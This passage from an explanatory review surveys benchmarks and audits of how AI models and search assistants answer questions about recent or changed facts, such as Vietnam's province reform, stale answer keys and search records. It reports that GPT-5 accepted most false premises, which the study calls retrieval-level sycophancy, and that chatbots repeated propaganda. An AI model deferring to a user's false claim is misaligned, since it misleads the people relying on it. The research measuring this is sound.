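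Search helped less in Hindi, where it raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 15 points, from about 60% to 75.4%. This supports the view that the Hindi problem lies mainly in search, since GPT-5 did about as well from memory in Hindi as models generally did in English.

### False premises

People often misremember the news, so the team also tested questions containing a false premise. They took English-language questions from four days, changed one fact in each, such as the person involved or the timing, and added a sixth option such as "None of the above". The four models they tested had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions. The results for 100 altered questions were as follows.

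| Model | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises, and its accuracy was close to the 17% expected from random guessing. Grok 4 often chose the right answer without pointing out the false premise, while Claude often pointed it out but then chose a wrong answer.

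Suzgun and colleagues describe this as sycophancy at the retrieval level. They write that the model takes the user's version of events as true, then searches for and assembles information that fits, whereas in ordinary sycophancy it defers to the user's opinion.

The results could also come from the model never checking the premise. The civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson died in February 2026, aged 84. The altered question stated that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84 and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.", cited Wikipedia's article about the son, and chose the closest option. The name is right for the son, and GPT-5 did not repeat the claim that he had died. It seems to have considered only the question about the name.

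The false premise may also have misdirected the search, if GPT-5 put "Jesse Jackson Jr." into its query. The multiple-choice format may matter too, because it resembles an exam, and exam questions normally state true facts.

Claude's results are more compatible with deference. It detected 78 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so at least 32 times it detected the mistake and still chose a wrong option. Deference could explain this, but so could a failure to find the correct fact. The team mentions both failed searches and wrong choices made despite a warning in the model's reasoning.

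The test measures how often an assistant accepts a false premise, and both deference to the user and failed checking may contribute. To separate them, the team would have had to keep the retrieved pages the same and vary who made the false claim. The altered questions were also more contrived than most real mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive and do not treat them as an error rate for everyday use.

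### Audits built on false claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favorable picture. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one like "Did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true, like "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" In July 2026, NewsGuard researchers put the questions by hand to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access.

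On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. All six chatbots pointed out that the question about the monastery rested on a false premise, since Russia had shelled it. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it presented a fake magazine report as real and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

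Stale memory can't explain failures on most of these questions, because they concern invented events, which were never true. Those failures must come from a bad source, a missing check, hallucination or tailoring. NPR found some evidence of bad sources. State-aligned websites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, and may have misled it. But some stories may have had little reliable coverage, which would make both state-aligned sources and errors more likely.

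The paired questions help diagnose errors, though the three-quarters figure combines the results for both versions. If an assistant fails on both versions, the error can be explained without the leading wording. If it repeatedly fails only on the leading version, the wording probably made a difference, either by changing the search query or by making the assistant defer to the user. The original results may no longer be reproducible, since Google said that some answers had changed after the test.

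A failure rate can also include answers that contain no false statement, such as refusals, which leave the user uninformed but don't repeat a false claim. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report another NewsGuard audit, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24%. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

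Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) found that leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that this was about twice the rate of a year earlier. Over that year, companies had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts. Both changes improved some answers but also gave the chatbots more chances to repeat falsehoods. The 35% figure measures how often chatbots repeated false claims, whereas the 2026 audits measure how often they failed to debunk them, so the figures do not show a trend.

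In its trial, Full Fact asked questions before and after publishing each fact check and found 39 major errors, but these offer less evidence about outdated knowledge than their number might suggest. The published list groups errors by claim, with 33 entries from before publication and six from after. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern images or videos. A model that mistakes a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv may have failed to recognise or even open the video, and none of the four causes describes that failure well.

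The text-based errors are more relevant. One Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence, which suggests it relied on bad sources. Grok wrongly stated that the political party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Its training data may have predated the promise, or its search may have missed it, but the published description does not show which.

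On five of the 33 claims, at least one model still gave a wrong answer after Full Fact published its corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, was wrong on two of them. For example, it still misidentified footage of a September 2025 march as footage of one in May 2026. None of these audits covers the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since September 2026.

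## Benchmarks built from facts whose answers changed

Changed-fact benchmarks ask about facts whose answers have changed, which most questions in the news audits do not. The most useful ones store the old answer beside the new one, so a grader can tell outdated answers from ones that were never true. They also include similar facts that did not change. If a model does equally badly on those, something other than the change explains its errors.

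### Scoring one item

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam completed a reform that reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) turned the official tables of this reform into 7,995 questions in Vietnamese. For the question of which province-level unit the area of Bình Dương is in, the dataset stores the current answer, "Ho Chi Minh City", and the earlier one, "Bình Dương". A program sorts short written answers into four groups.

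| Answer | Label | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | Correct | True since the reform |
| Bình Dương | Outdated | True until the reform |
| Bình Dương, now part of Ho Chi Minh City | Both | The model mentions the change |
| Đồng Nai, a neighboring province | Other | Matches neither stored answer |

In a test without search, the label "outdated" points to stale memory. In a live assistant, an outdated answer could equally come from an old cached page. The label "other" covers refusals, blank answers and invented answers. It would also cover an answer older than the one stored in the benchmark, such as the football coach Llama-2 named even though he had left before the model's cutoff.

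The controls are places that the reform left alone, such as the commune of Mù Cả, which kept both its name and its province. Seven small models that did not know about the reform answered 73–91% of the questions about such places correctly. Where both the commune and its province had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly, and 88–95% of their answers were the old ones. The models could therefore handle the question format, and their errors followed the change. (The control questions name the place that is also the answer, so a high score there does not prove that a model knows Vietnamese geography.)

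### From dated questions to stored old answers

Early benchmarks tested whether models could match facts to dates. SituatedQA (2021) collected questions whose answers depend on when someone asks them, TimeQA (2021) put a date in the question, and TempLAMA (2022) tested models on facts that change from year to year. TimeQA had no unchanged facts for comparison and did not score old answers separately.

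*Carpe Diem* (2023) introduced EvolvingQA, a benchmark built from monthly changes to Wikipedia, to test whether further training brings a model up to date. The models struggled to learn the new facts and failed to forget the old ones. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorted facts into stable, evolved and uncharted ones, the last being new to the model. Separating evolved from uncharted facts helps with diagnosis, because a model can give an outdated answer only if there was an earlier answer to learn.

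### How much worse models do on changed facts

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called evolveQA from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and dated World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks how many of Amazon's regions support a search product called Kendra. For each of the 12 models tested, the correct answer was the latest one before that model's stated cutoff, so no model lost marks for missing later changes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified each free-form answer as current, outdated or incorrect, with about 96% accuracy.

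On the Amazon and WHO questions, every model did worse on changed facts than on a control set of static ones, by 6 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly answered 29.6% of the questions about changed Amazon facts and 55.4% of those about static ones. On the Microsoft questions, the gap ranged from 0 to 27 points, and two small models scored below 20% on both kinds of question. Outdated answers made up 23–54% of free-form answers and were more common than answers that had never been true.

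The static facts came from different documents and may have been easier, which could explain part of the gap. Some changes also add to an old answer without replacing it. If Kendra gains a second way of looking up users, the old answer is incomplete but still true. When Nakshatri and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that included a superseded answer as an option, scores fell further, by about 15 points for GPT-4.1-mini on the Amazon and WHO questions. Models thus seem more likely to choose an old answer than another wrong option.

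An answer can also give the correct name and still contain an error. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDBench, which generates questions from tables that record when each fact began and ended. For example, Michel Temer's term as president of Brazil ended on 1 January 2019, so a program can use his row to generate a question about whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. Adding a row for a new president updates the questions automatically.

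TDBench also checks the dates a model gives to support its answer. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models averaged 56.9% when only the answer had to be right and 35.2% when the dates had to be right too. One model correctly named Sweden's current monarch but got the start of his reign wrong, an error that a benchmark checking only the name would have missed. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's assistants would do.

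### Old answers from models that know the new one

An outdated answer does not prove that the new fact is missing from the model's weights. When models gave an outdated free-form answer, Nakshatri and colleagues asked the same question again as multiple choice. The models then picked the current answer in 32% of cases for the WHO questions, 41% for Microsoft and 45% for Amazon. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, so the models likely knew the answer in fewer cases.

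Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, define a stricter test for what they call parametric temporal conflict. Let *q* be a question such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?" and *c* a date on which the newer holder was in office. A model has a conflict if both of these conditions hold:

- P(old holder | *q*) > P(new holder | *q*)
- P(new holder | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(old holder | *q*, *c*)

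That is, the model assigns the older name a higher probability than the newer one when the question has no date, but a much lower probability when the question has a date. With a date, the newer name could have the higher probability even if the model assigns both names very low probabilities. To exclude such cases, Hossain and colleagues also require the newer name to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or part of a word) when the question has a date, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token.

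The test covered 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairs and head coaches. The four models were open base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. Depending on the model, 28–66% of the handovers passed the probability filter, and 4.1–10.3% of those showed a conflict. A short prefix such as "In 2024:" restored the newer holder in 61–81% of the conflicts, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date answer did so in only 15–42%.

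The 61–81% figure mainly shows how often a second dated wording works, because the definition already selects cases in which one does. The method also compares the probabilities of two names that the researchers supply. When the models wrote freely, no intervention consistently produced the newer name. The older holder outscored the newer one in about 53–54% of all handovers, but at most about one in eight of those cases were confirmed conflicts. In the rest, the newer name failed the filter or the date did not reverse the preference.

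Only six handovers produced a conflict in all four models. Another model may have no conflict about the same fact, so an investigator has to test the model that made the error.

Phan and Nguyen found a similar pattern in the written answers of deployed models. They asked 67 models, without search, which province certain old communes and wards are in. They counted the 2025 reform as part of a model's knowledge if the model gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold, including GPT-6, Grok-4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. When the question began with "As of" and a recent month, six of the 20 gave only the new province 100% of the time.

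The strict score makes some models look more out of date than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its answers, but in 70% it gave the old province and then mentioned the change. The questions may also have prompted old answers, because they used old addresses with districts that no longer exist. When asked about places by their new names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 85–93% of the time, though a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Outdated place names in a question can therefore lead some models to an outdated answer even if the user has expressed no belief about the matter.

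A hint can also prompt guesses or cause new errors. MiniMax-M3 went from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reform, but a date alone barely helped, so it had probably guessed a likely merger partner. On the control questions, which were about places whose province had not changed, adding a date lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by 18–21 points because both models began to name a neighboring province. An investigator who adds a date to a question should therefore also add it to a few questions about unchanged facts.

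### Dates that the user does not see

A live assistant usually gets the current date from its system prompt, but the date may have less effect there than in the question. Phan and Nguyen gave 12 models today's date in the system prompt, with reasoning (the steps a model writes out before answering) switched off. Ten still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Putting "As of" and the date in the question reduced such answers for all eight models in a direct comparison, by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. With reasoning on, seven of eight models gave no old-only answers to the dated question. Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons only after seeing earlier results. The comparisons also all concern a single reform, so results may differ for other facts.

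Telling a model the current date can help only if it has learned the new fact. In *When Facts Change* (not the evolveQA paper), Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar studied both stable facts and facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs. According to Phan and Nguyen, telling those models the date and their cutoff brought mostly small gains. In evolveQA, a hint giving the current date generally did not help, but the date given was earlier than the model's cutoff.

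The hidden date also affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with each date in 2024 in turn in the system prompt, changing nothing else. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics problems. The difference between two ordinary days is smaller, and no date was consistently better than the others.

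Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (*The Date You Didn't Set*, 2026) measured that difference for six open models. Switching between two plausible dates changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but overall accuracy moved by only about 2 points because most changes cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3% of answers. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they checked fixes the date by default.

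This is another reason to be cautious about retests like those after Maduro's capture. When someone repeats a question two days later, the date in the system prompt has probably changed, and that alone can change the answer. Neither study tested news questions with search, so the size of the effect on such questions is unknown.

Dates attached to search results can also mislead a model. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the August 2024 version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025. Each version also had a collection date, which records when someone downloaded the page, not which version is newer. The researchers labelled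 one version as collected on 16 July and the other on 17 July, then swapped the labels.

Across 595 pages, five open models were 37.6–51.4 points less accurate when the older version was labelled with the date in the question. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. On a separate set of 128 pages, the models still lost 38–51 points when told not to choose by collection date. The effect was even larger for invented people and companies, so it does not depend on the models remembering answers. In such a case, the assistant has the right page, dated correctly, and still gives an outdated answer because of an irrelevant label. The effect was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Wikipedia pages, so the problem may be less serious in the strongest assistants.

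### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which its answers reflect a given subject. Phan and Nguyen cite *Dated Data* (2024), by Cheng and colleagues, for the finding that effective cutoffs are often earlier than the reported ones. Phan and Nguyen suggest that this lag and the large amount of older text about the old provinces may explain why models keep using the old map.

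Information about an event also enters training data gradually. Vietnam's parliament adopted the new provinces on 12 June 2025, almost three weeks before the new system began to operate. A model whose training data ended between those dates could have learned about the reform without its details. Even models that had learned about the reform were less accurate on its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the right new province for all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name. For communes and wards with new names, they gave the right name only 40–65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Few texts mention any single commune, so rarity may explain this gap better than timing.

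A stated cutoff can still be fairly reliable. Nakshatri and colleagues tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a method that estimates whether a document was in the training data. In all three sources they used, documents from before the cutoff scored differently from later ones.

Comparing the date of the event with the model's cutoff is therefore only a first step in explaining a single wrong answer. If the event came shortly before the cutoff, the model may not have learned it. If it came well before, the model may have learned it and still give the old answer. Asking the same model again with search off and a date in the question can help tell these two cases apart. A correct answer suggests the model had learned the new fact, while a wrong one leaves both possibilities open.

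### Facts and conditions that the benchmarks leave out

Many of these benchmarks draw on Wikidata, often for facts about who holds an office, so their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two earlier studies that disagreed about whether supplied text corrects a model more easily on changing facts or on static ones. Each result held under its original conditions, but neither did when the researchers swapped the datasets and methods and tried models of other sizes.

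In law, an old answer can remain correct for its own period. For *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. A duty rate that a later order replaced is still the correct answer to a question about a date when it applied, so a grader needs to know which date the question concerns before calling an answer outdated. The best of nine models averaged 68.5%. Models did much worse at recognizing that a rule they were given did not apply to the date in question, and the top score on that task was 26.7%.

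*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests models on medical guidelines that have changed. Models judge the outdated recommendation and the updated one as separate statements, and some accept both. If the test had included only the outdated statement, accepting it would have looked like a sign of outdated knowledge, when the model may simply tend to agree with whatever it reads.

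Most of the results above come from models without search. They show what an assistant might answer if it skipped the search or found nothing useful, but not how often that happens. The questions contain no information about the user, so it is easier to attribute an old answer to memory, but the benchmarks cannot measure tailoring.

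## Benchmarks refreshed from the news and the web

A fixed set of questions becomes a worse test of search over time, because newer models may have learned the answers in training and some answers stop being true. In *LiveSearchBench* (2025), models without search often matched models with search on older sets such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The comparison favored the models without search, which got credit if any of several attempts was right, while the models with search had one attempt. Some researchers therefore write new questions on a schedule, as the audit based on daily BBC articles did for two weeks. Others keep the questions and update the answers, or use a program to find changed facts in a database.

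### Weekly quizzes and maintained answers

In June 2022, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, began publishing about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. They ran a Google search for each question and saved the articles it returned. Over the first year's 1,470 questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 66.5% with the retrieved articles and 44.9% without. The researchers themselves, using Google, scored 96.7% on a sample of 300 questions. These figures are now out of date, and AIMS's *RealTime QA*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

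StreamingQA (2022) used questions about dated news articles but did not refresh them after its release. FreshQA (2023) keeps the same 600 questions and updates their answers. FreshLLMs, the project behind it, posted a new dated answer key about once a week. About a quarter of the questions contain a false premise, which the model has to point out. These questions also need updating, because a false premise can become true. For example, the premise of "Why did the US capture Nicolás Maduro?" was false on 2 January 2026 but true a day later.

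Published FreshQA scores leave room for improvement, though newer models have overtaken the ones tested. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 500 of the questions. The models scored 46–63% without search and 63–76% with their companies' own search tools. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) selected FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly. On these, search raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.4% to 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 42.9% to 79.6%. The percentages imply a subset of only 49 questions, so GPT-5.4 gained eight correct answers.

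Newer sets are harder. The best score in the same study on SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models kept failing it, was 56.2%. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) generates questions from fresh news, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60.5% of its human-checked questions correctly. The same model had scored 93.7% on the multiple-choice questions from BBC articles, so "accuracy on recent news" depends heavily on who writes the questions and in what format. Switching search off in *LiveNewsBench* lowered models' accuracy by 17 to 74.5 percentage points.

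### Building a question from two snapshots

Writing questions by hand every week takes a lot of work. *LiveSearchBench* automates this with Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. *DynaQuest* (2025) also generates questions from changes that a program detects between versions of a source.

The first step is to compare two snapshots of the database, an earlier one G₀ and a later one G₁. The program collects two kinds of difference:

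- additions: triples that are in G₁ but not in G₀
- updates: pairs (s, r, o₁) in G₀ and (s, r, o₂) in G₁, where o₁ ≠ o₂

In the running example, an August snapshot would contain (this country, head of government, Adler) and a December snapshot would contain (this country, head of government, Berg), so the program would record an update.

Most raw differences are useless for this purpose. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata and found that most changes came from reorganizing the database, such as reclassifying the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". *LiveSearchBench* therefore filters the differences in its second step. It discards relations such as "image" and "official website", entities with incomplete records or very ambiguous names, and statements that are duplicated, contradictory or marked as deprecated.

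Third, the program writes questions at three levels of difficulty. A level 1 question uses one triple, such as "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?" (Brazil). A level 2 question combines conditions until only one answer fits, such as which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr (Cristiano Ronaldo). A level 3 question makes a condition vaguer, for example by replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another condition to make the answer unique again.

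The check for uniqueness uses SPARQL, the language for querying Wikidata. For a level 1 question, the query returns at most two objects that fit the subject and relation, and the program keeps the question only if there is exactly one. It repeats the check after turning the query into ordinary English, because rewording can make a question ambiguous again. Five doctoral researchers then reviewed the 600 questions used in the experiments.

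Two weaknesses remain. A query can show that an answer is unique in Wikidata, but the database may lack a second footballer who also fits. A triple that is new to Wikidata may also describe an old event. An editor might add a 1990 appointment in July 2025, and a model could have learned about it long before. Ronaldo had joined Al Nassr by January 2023, so even the sample question about him does not require recent knowledge.

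The comparison also yields the old answer to every updated fact, which a grader could use to recognize outdated answers, as the changed-fact benchmarks do. But *LiveSearchBench* scores only whether the response exactly matches the current answer, so "Adler" and "Castel" would both count as wrong.

### Before and after training

*LiveSearchBench* has one batch of 300 questions based on changes between September and December 2021, and another based on changes between May and August 2025. The models were released in 2024, so their training data probably included many of the 2021 facts but could not have included events from the summer of 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels, when the models answered directly and when they were given up to three retrieved passages.

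| Model | 2021, no search | 2021, search | 2025, no search | 2025, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 | 36.3 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 40.3 | 6.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 | 52.8 | 7.0 | 26.6 |

Without search, every model did much worse on the 2025 questions, which is the recency gap the benchmark was built to measure. Search did not close the gap, and Qwen2.5 14B with search answered about half as many of the 2025 questions as of the 2021 ones.

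According to the paper, search helped substantially more on the 2025 batch, which is true in relative terms. The 14B model's score rose to 3.8 times its original level on the 2025 questions and 2.5 times on the 2021 questions. In percentage points, however, all three Qwen models gained more on the 2021 questions, and the Llama model gained about the same on both.

Missing knowledge alone cannot explain why search worked less well on the newer questions. One possible reason is thin coverage on the web. In the 2025 batch, some models with search did worse on level 1 than on level 2, although level 1 should be easier. The researchers suggest that single new triples often concern obscure people and places, whereas the extra conditions at level 2 give the search engine more information to match. They also acknowledge that the 2025 batch may have been harder by chance. A model that already knows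 a 2021 fact can also recognize the right passage more easily, or answer correctly when the search fails. The comparison would be cleaner if the subjects in both batches were equally well known. The tested models are also small and old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's assistants.

### Evidence from the wrong year

A correct answer does not prove that the search worked. Suppose that in August 2026 an assistant reads a page from 2024 and names Adler as the current officeholder. The answer is right because Adler is still in office. By October Adler has left, so when the assistant reads the same page and gives the same answer, it is wrong. A benchmark that scores only final answers would record a success in August and a failure in October, although the search returned the same old page both times.

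*TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) scores the retrieved documents instead. It dates from January 2026 and contains 1,730 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on 13 subjects from Bitcoin to genealogy. Many require evidence from more than one period. To answer how Bitcoin changed between 2017 and 2024, for example, a system needs documents about both years. A keyword search could return several pages about Bitcoin in 2015, which match the topic but not the dates.

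A language model judges whether each of the top *k* results helps with the temporal part of the question, and which of the required periods it covers. Three of the scores are:

- **Temporal relevance:** the number of temporally relevant results divided by *k*.
- **Temporal precision:** for each relevant result, the share of results up to and including that rank that are relevant, averaged over the relevant results.
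- **Temporal coverage:** the share of required periods for which at least one result has evidence.

If only the first and fourth of ten results are relevant, temporal relevance is 2/10, or 0.2, and temporal precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. If the question needs both 2017 and 2024 but both relevant results cover only 2017, temporal coverage is 1/2. Precision alone can mislead, because one relevant result followed by nine irrelevant ones scores a perfect 1.

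The best retrieval system covered 72.4% of the required periods in its top ten results, compared with 32.8% for BM25, a standard keyword method. The highest temporal relevance was 41.3%, so even the best system returned mostly results that did not help with the temporal part of the question.

Abdallah and colleagues then gave the retrieved documents to Llama 3 70B and had GPT-4o grade its answers out of 100. Llama scored 77.3 with no documents, 80.5 with the correct ones, and 73.8–75.6 with those from three retrieval systems. The researchers suggest that, for complex questions about time, evidence from the wrong period is worse than none. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the systems also retrieved documents that were off-topic or incomplete. Testing it would require changing only the period that the documents covered. The scores are also only indirect evidence about recent news,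 because nearly half the questions concern events before 1900 and only 162 concern 2020 or later.

### When the answer key is out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated the answer keys of five popular benchmarks had become. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change. A program then looked up the current answer to each question on Wikipedia and, if necessary, the wider web. They compared that answer with the benchmark's answer key and with the answers of eight language models.

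The drift score is the share of these time-sensitive questions whose answer key differs from the current answer. The misleading rate is the share where the model's answer matches the current answer but not the key, so a grader would wrongly mark it as an error. The results below are from July 2025.

| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 19.9% |
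| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 22.1% |

The misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1% across all eight models. Both measures cover only time-sensitive questions, so the share of errors in a whole benchmark is lower.

The figures for Natural Questions look suspicious. They show that 24.2% of the keys had drifted and that GPT-4o mini was wrongly penalized on 24.1% of the questions. An up-to-date answer can disagree with the key only where the key has drifted. If both figures are right, GPT-4o mini must have given the current answer in almost every such case, which would be remarkably good for a small model from 2024. GPT-4o mini also extracted the "current" answers from the retrieved pages, so the answers may match partly because the same model produced both. In a manual check,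 about 90% of the retrieved answers accurately reflected the pages found, though those pages could themselves have been wrong. Some of the measured drift is therefore probably lookup error, but the lookup's error rate would have to be much higher to explain most of it.

Documents supplied with a question can go out of date in the same way. BoolQ gives each question a supporting passage. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the benchmark's answer key. With them, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts. The passages seem to have shifted the model toward outdated answers.

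#### How an old key reverses a diagnosis

SelfAware gives China as the most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. An investigator who asks an assistant which country is the most populous might get "China" with search off and "India" with search on.

| | Old key: China | Current key: India |
|---|---|---|
| Search off: "China" | Right | Wrong |
| Search on: "India" | Wrong | Right |
| Apparent diagnosis | Search caused an error | Search corrected a stale-memory error |

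The answers are the same in both columns, but the old answer key makes a working search tool look like the cause of an error. It could also make "India" look like a hallucination, because that answer matches neither the fact the key lists as current nor any earlier one on record.

Benchmarks designed for changing facts have this problem too. When Hu and colleagues checked questions from three such sets by hand, 86% of the annotation errors they found were due to changes since the answers were recorded. In most of these cases the answer had changed, and in the rest the web page that once supported it no longer did. They separated these errors from the models' own before looking for causes.

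#### How often a key needs checking

How often an answer needs updating depends on the question. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for search-assisted models, sorts questions into four groups by how quickly their answers change, from within seconds to never. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". For 1,121 of its 4,031 questions, the rate of change itself depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but not at all between them.

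These rates are estimates by a language model, not records of actual changes. Piryani and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify each question 13 times and took the most common answer. On a sample of 240 questions, human annotators agreed with the model's class 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighboring class also counted. The labels are good enough to decide which answer keys to check first, but an investigator still has to look up the answer to the specific question.

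A rough calculation shows how quickly an answer key can go out of date. If an office changes hands every *m* years on average, and changes are equally likely at any time, the share of outdated answers after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). If *m* is four, 22% of the answers would be out of date after one year and 53% after three. Real changes often cluster around elections, so a key could stay accurate for years and then become wrong on many questions within weeks.

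FreshLLMs dated each answer key, which at least lets readers check which answers a study used. Aboah Boateng and colleagues describe their FreshQA test without giving this date. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses a program to compute the correct answer when the model answers, which suits questions whose answers change too fast for a weekly key.

### Finding the fault in the search records

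If the answer key is current, a lower score on new questions than on comparable old ones is evidence of a recency gap. To find out whether search caused a particular error, an investigator also needs to know what the search returned.

A July 2022 quiz in the RealTimeQA archive asked which "head of state" had announced his resignation that week. The answer key listed Boris Johnson, who was actually head of government. Without search, GPT-3 named Shinzo Abe, who had announced his resignation as Japan's prime minister in 2020. With search, it named Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York. The saved search results included two articles from August 2021 about Cuomo's resignation and none about Johnson's. The first answer looks like outdated knowledge from training and the second came from outdated sources, but the benchmark scores both as wrong without distinguishing them.

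Kasai and colleagues used such records to sort GPT-3's free-form answers from the first six weeks by hand. They attributed errors on 34% of the questions to retrieval and on 13% to reading, and concluded that better search mattered most. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which more often failed to use the evidence correctly than to find it, usually because conflicting documents misled them. The two results do not conflict, because search tools and models had both changed a great deal in the meantime and the newer questions were much harder.

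Keeping the search results fixed also lets researchers study how a model reads them. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) did this for seven combinations of models and settings. The models gave outdated answers in 87 of 1,366 cases (6.4%) when they used only the short extracts on the results page, and in 8 of 632 (1.3%) when they opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so the two groups of questions may have differed, but poorer search results cannot explain the gap.

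## Experiments that change the evidence the assistant receives

Search records show which pages an assistant had, but not whether a different page would have changed its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the evidence and keeping everything else the same. Suppose an assistant searches and still answers "Adler". An experimenter repeats the question but puts the article about Berg's swearing-in directly in the model's input. If the model now answers "Berg", it can use the article, so the fault lay earlier, for example in the query, the ranking or the choice of page to open. If it still answers "Adler", the fault lies in how the model uses evidence, and a better search would not have helped.

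The reverse experiment gives an outdated page to a model that answers correctly without one. If the answer becomes wrong, the page probably caused the error. Both designs are more precise than switching search off, which removes good and bad pages together. Both also need several attempts or several questions, because one answer can change by chance.

### Supplying the right page

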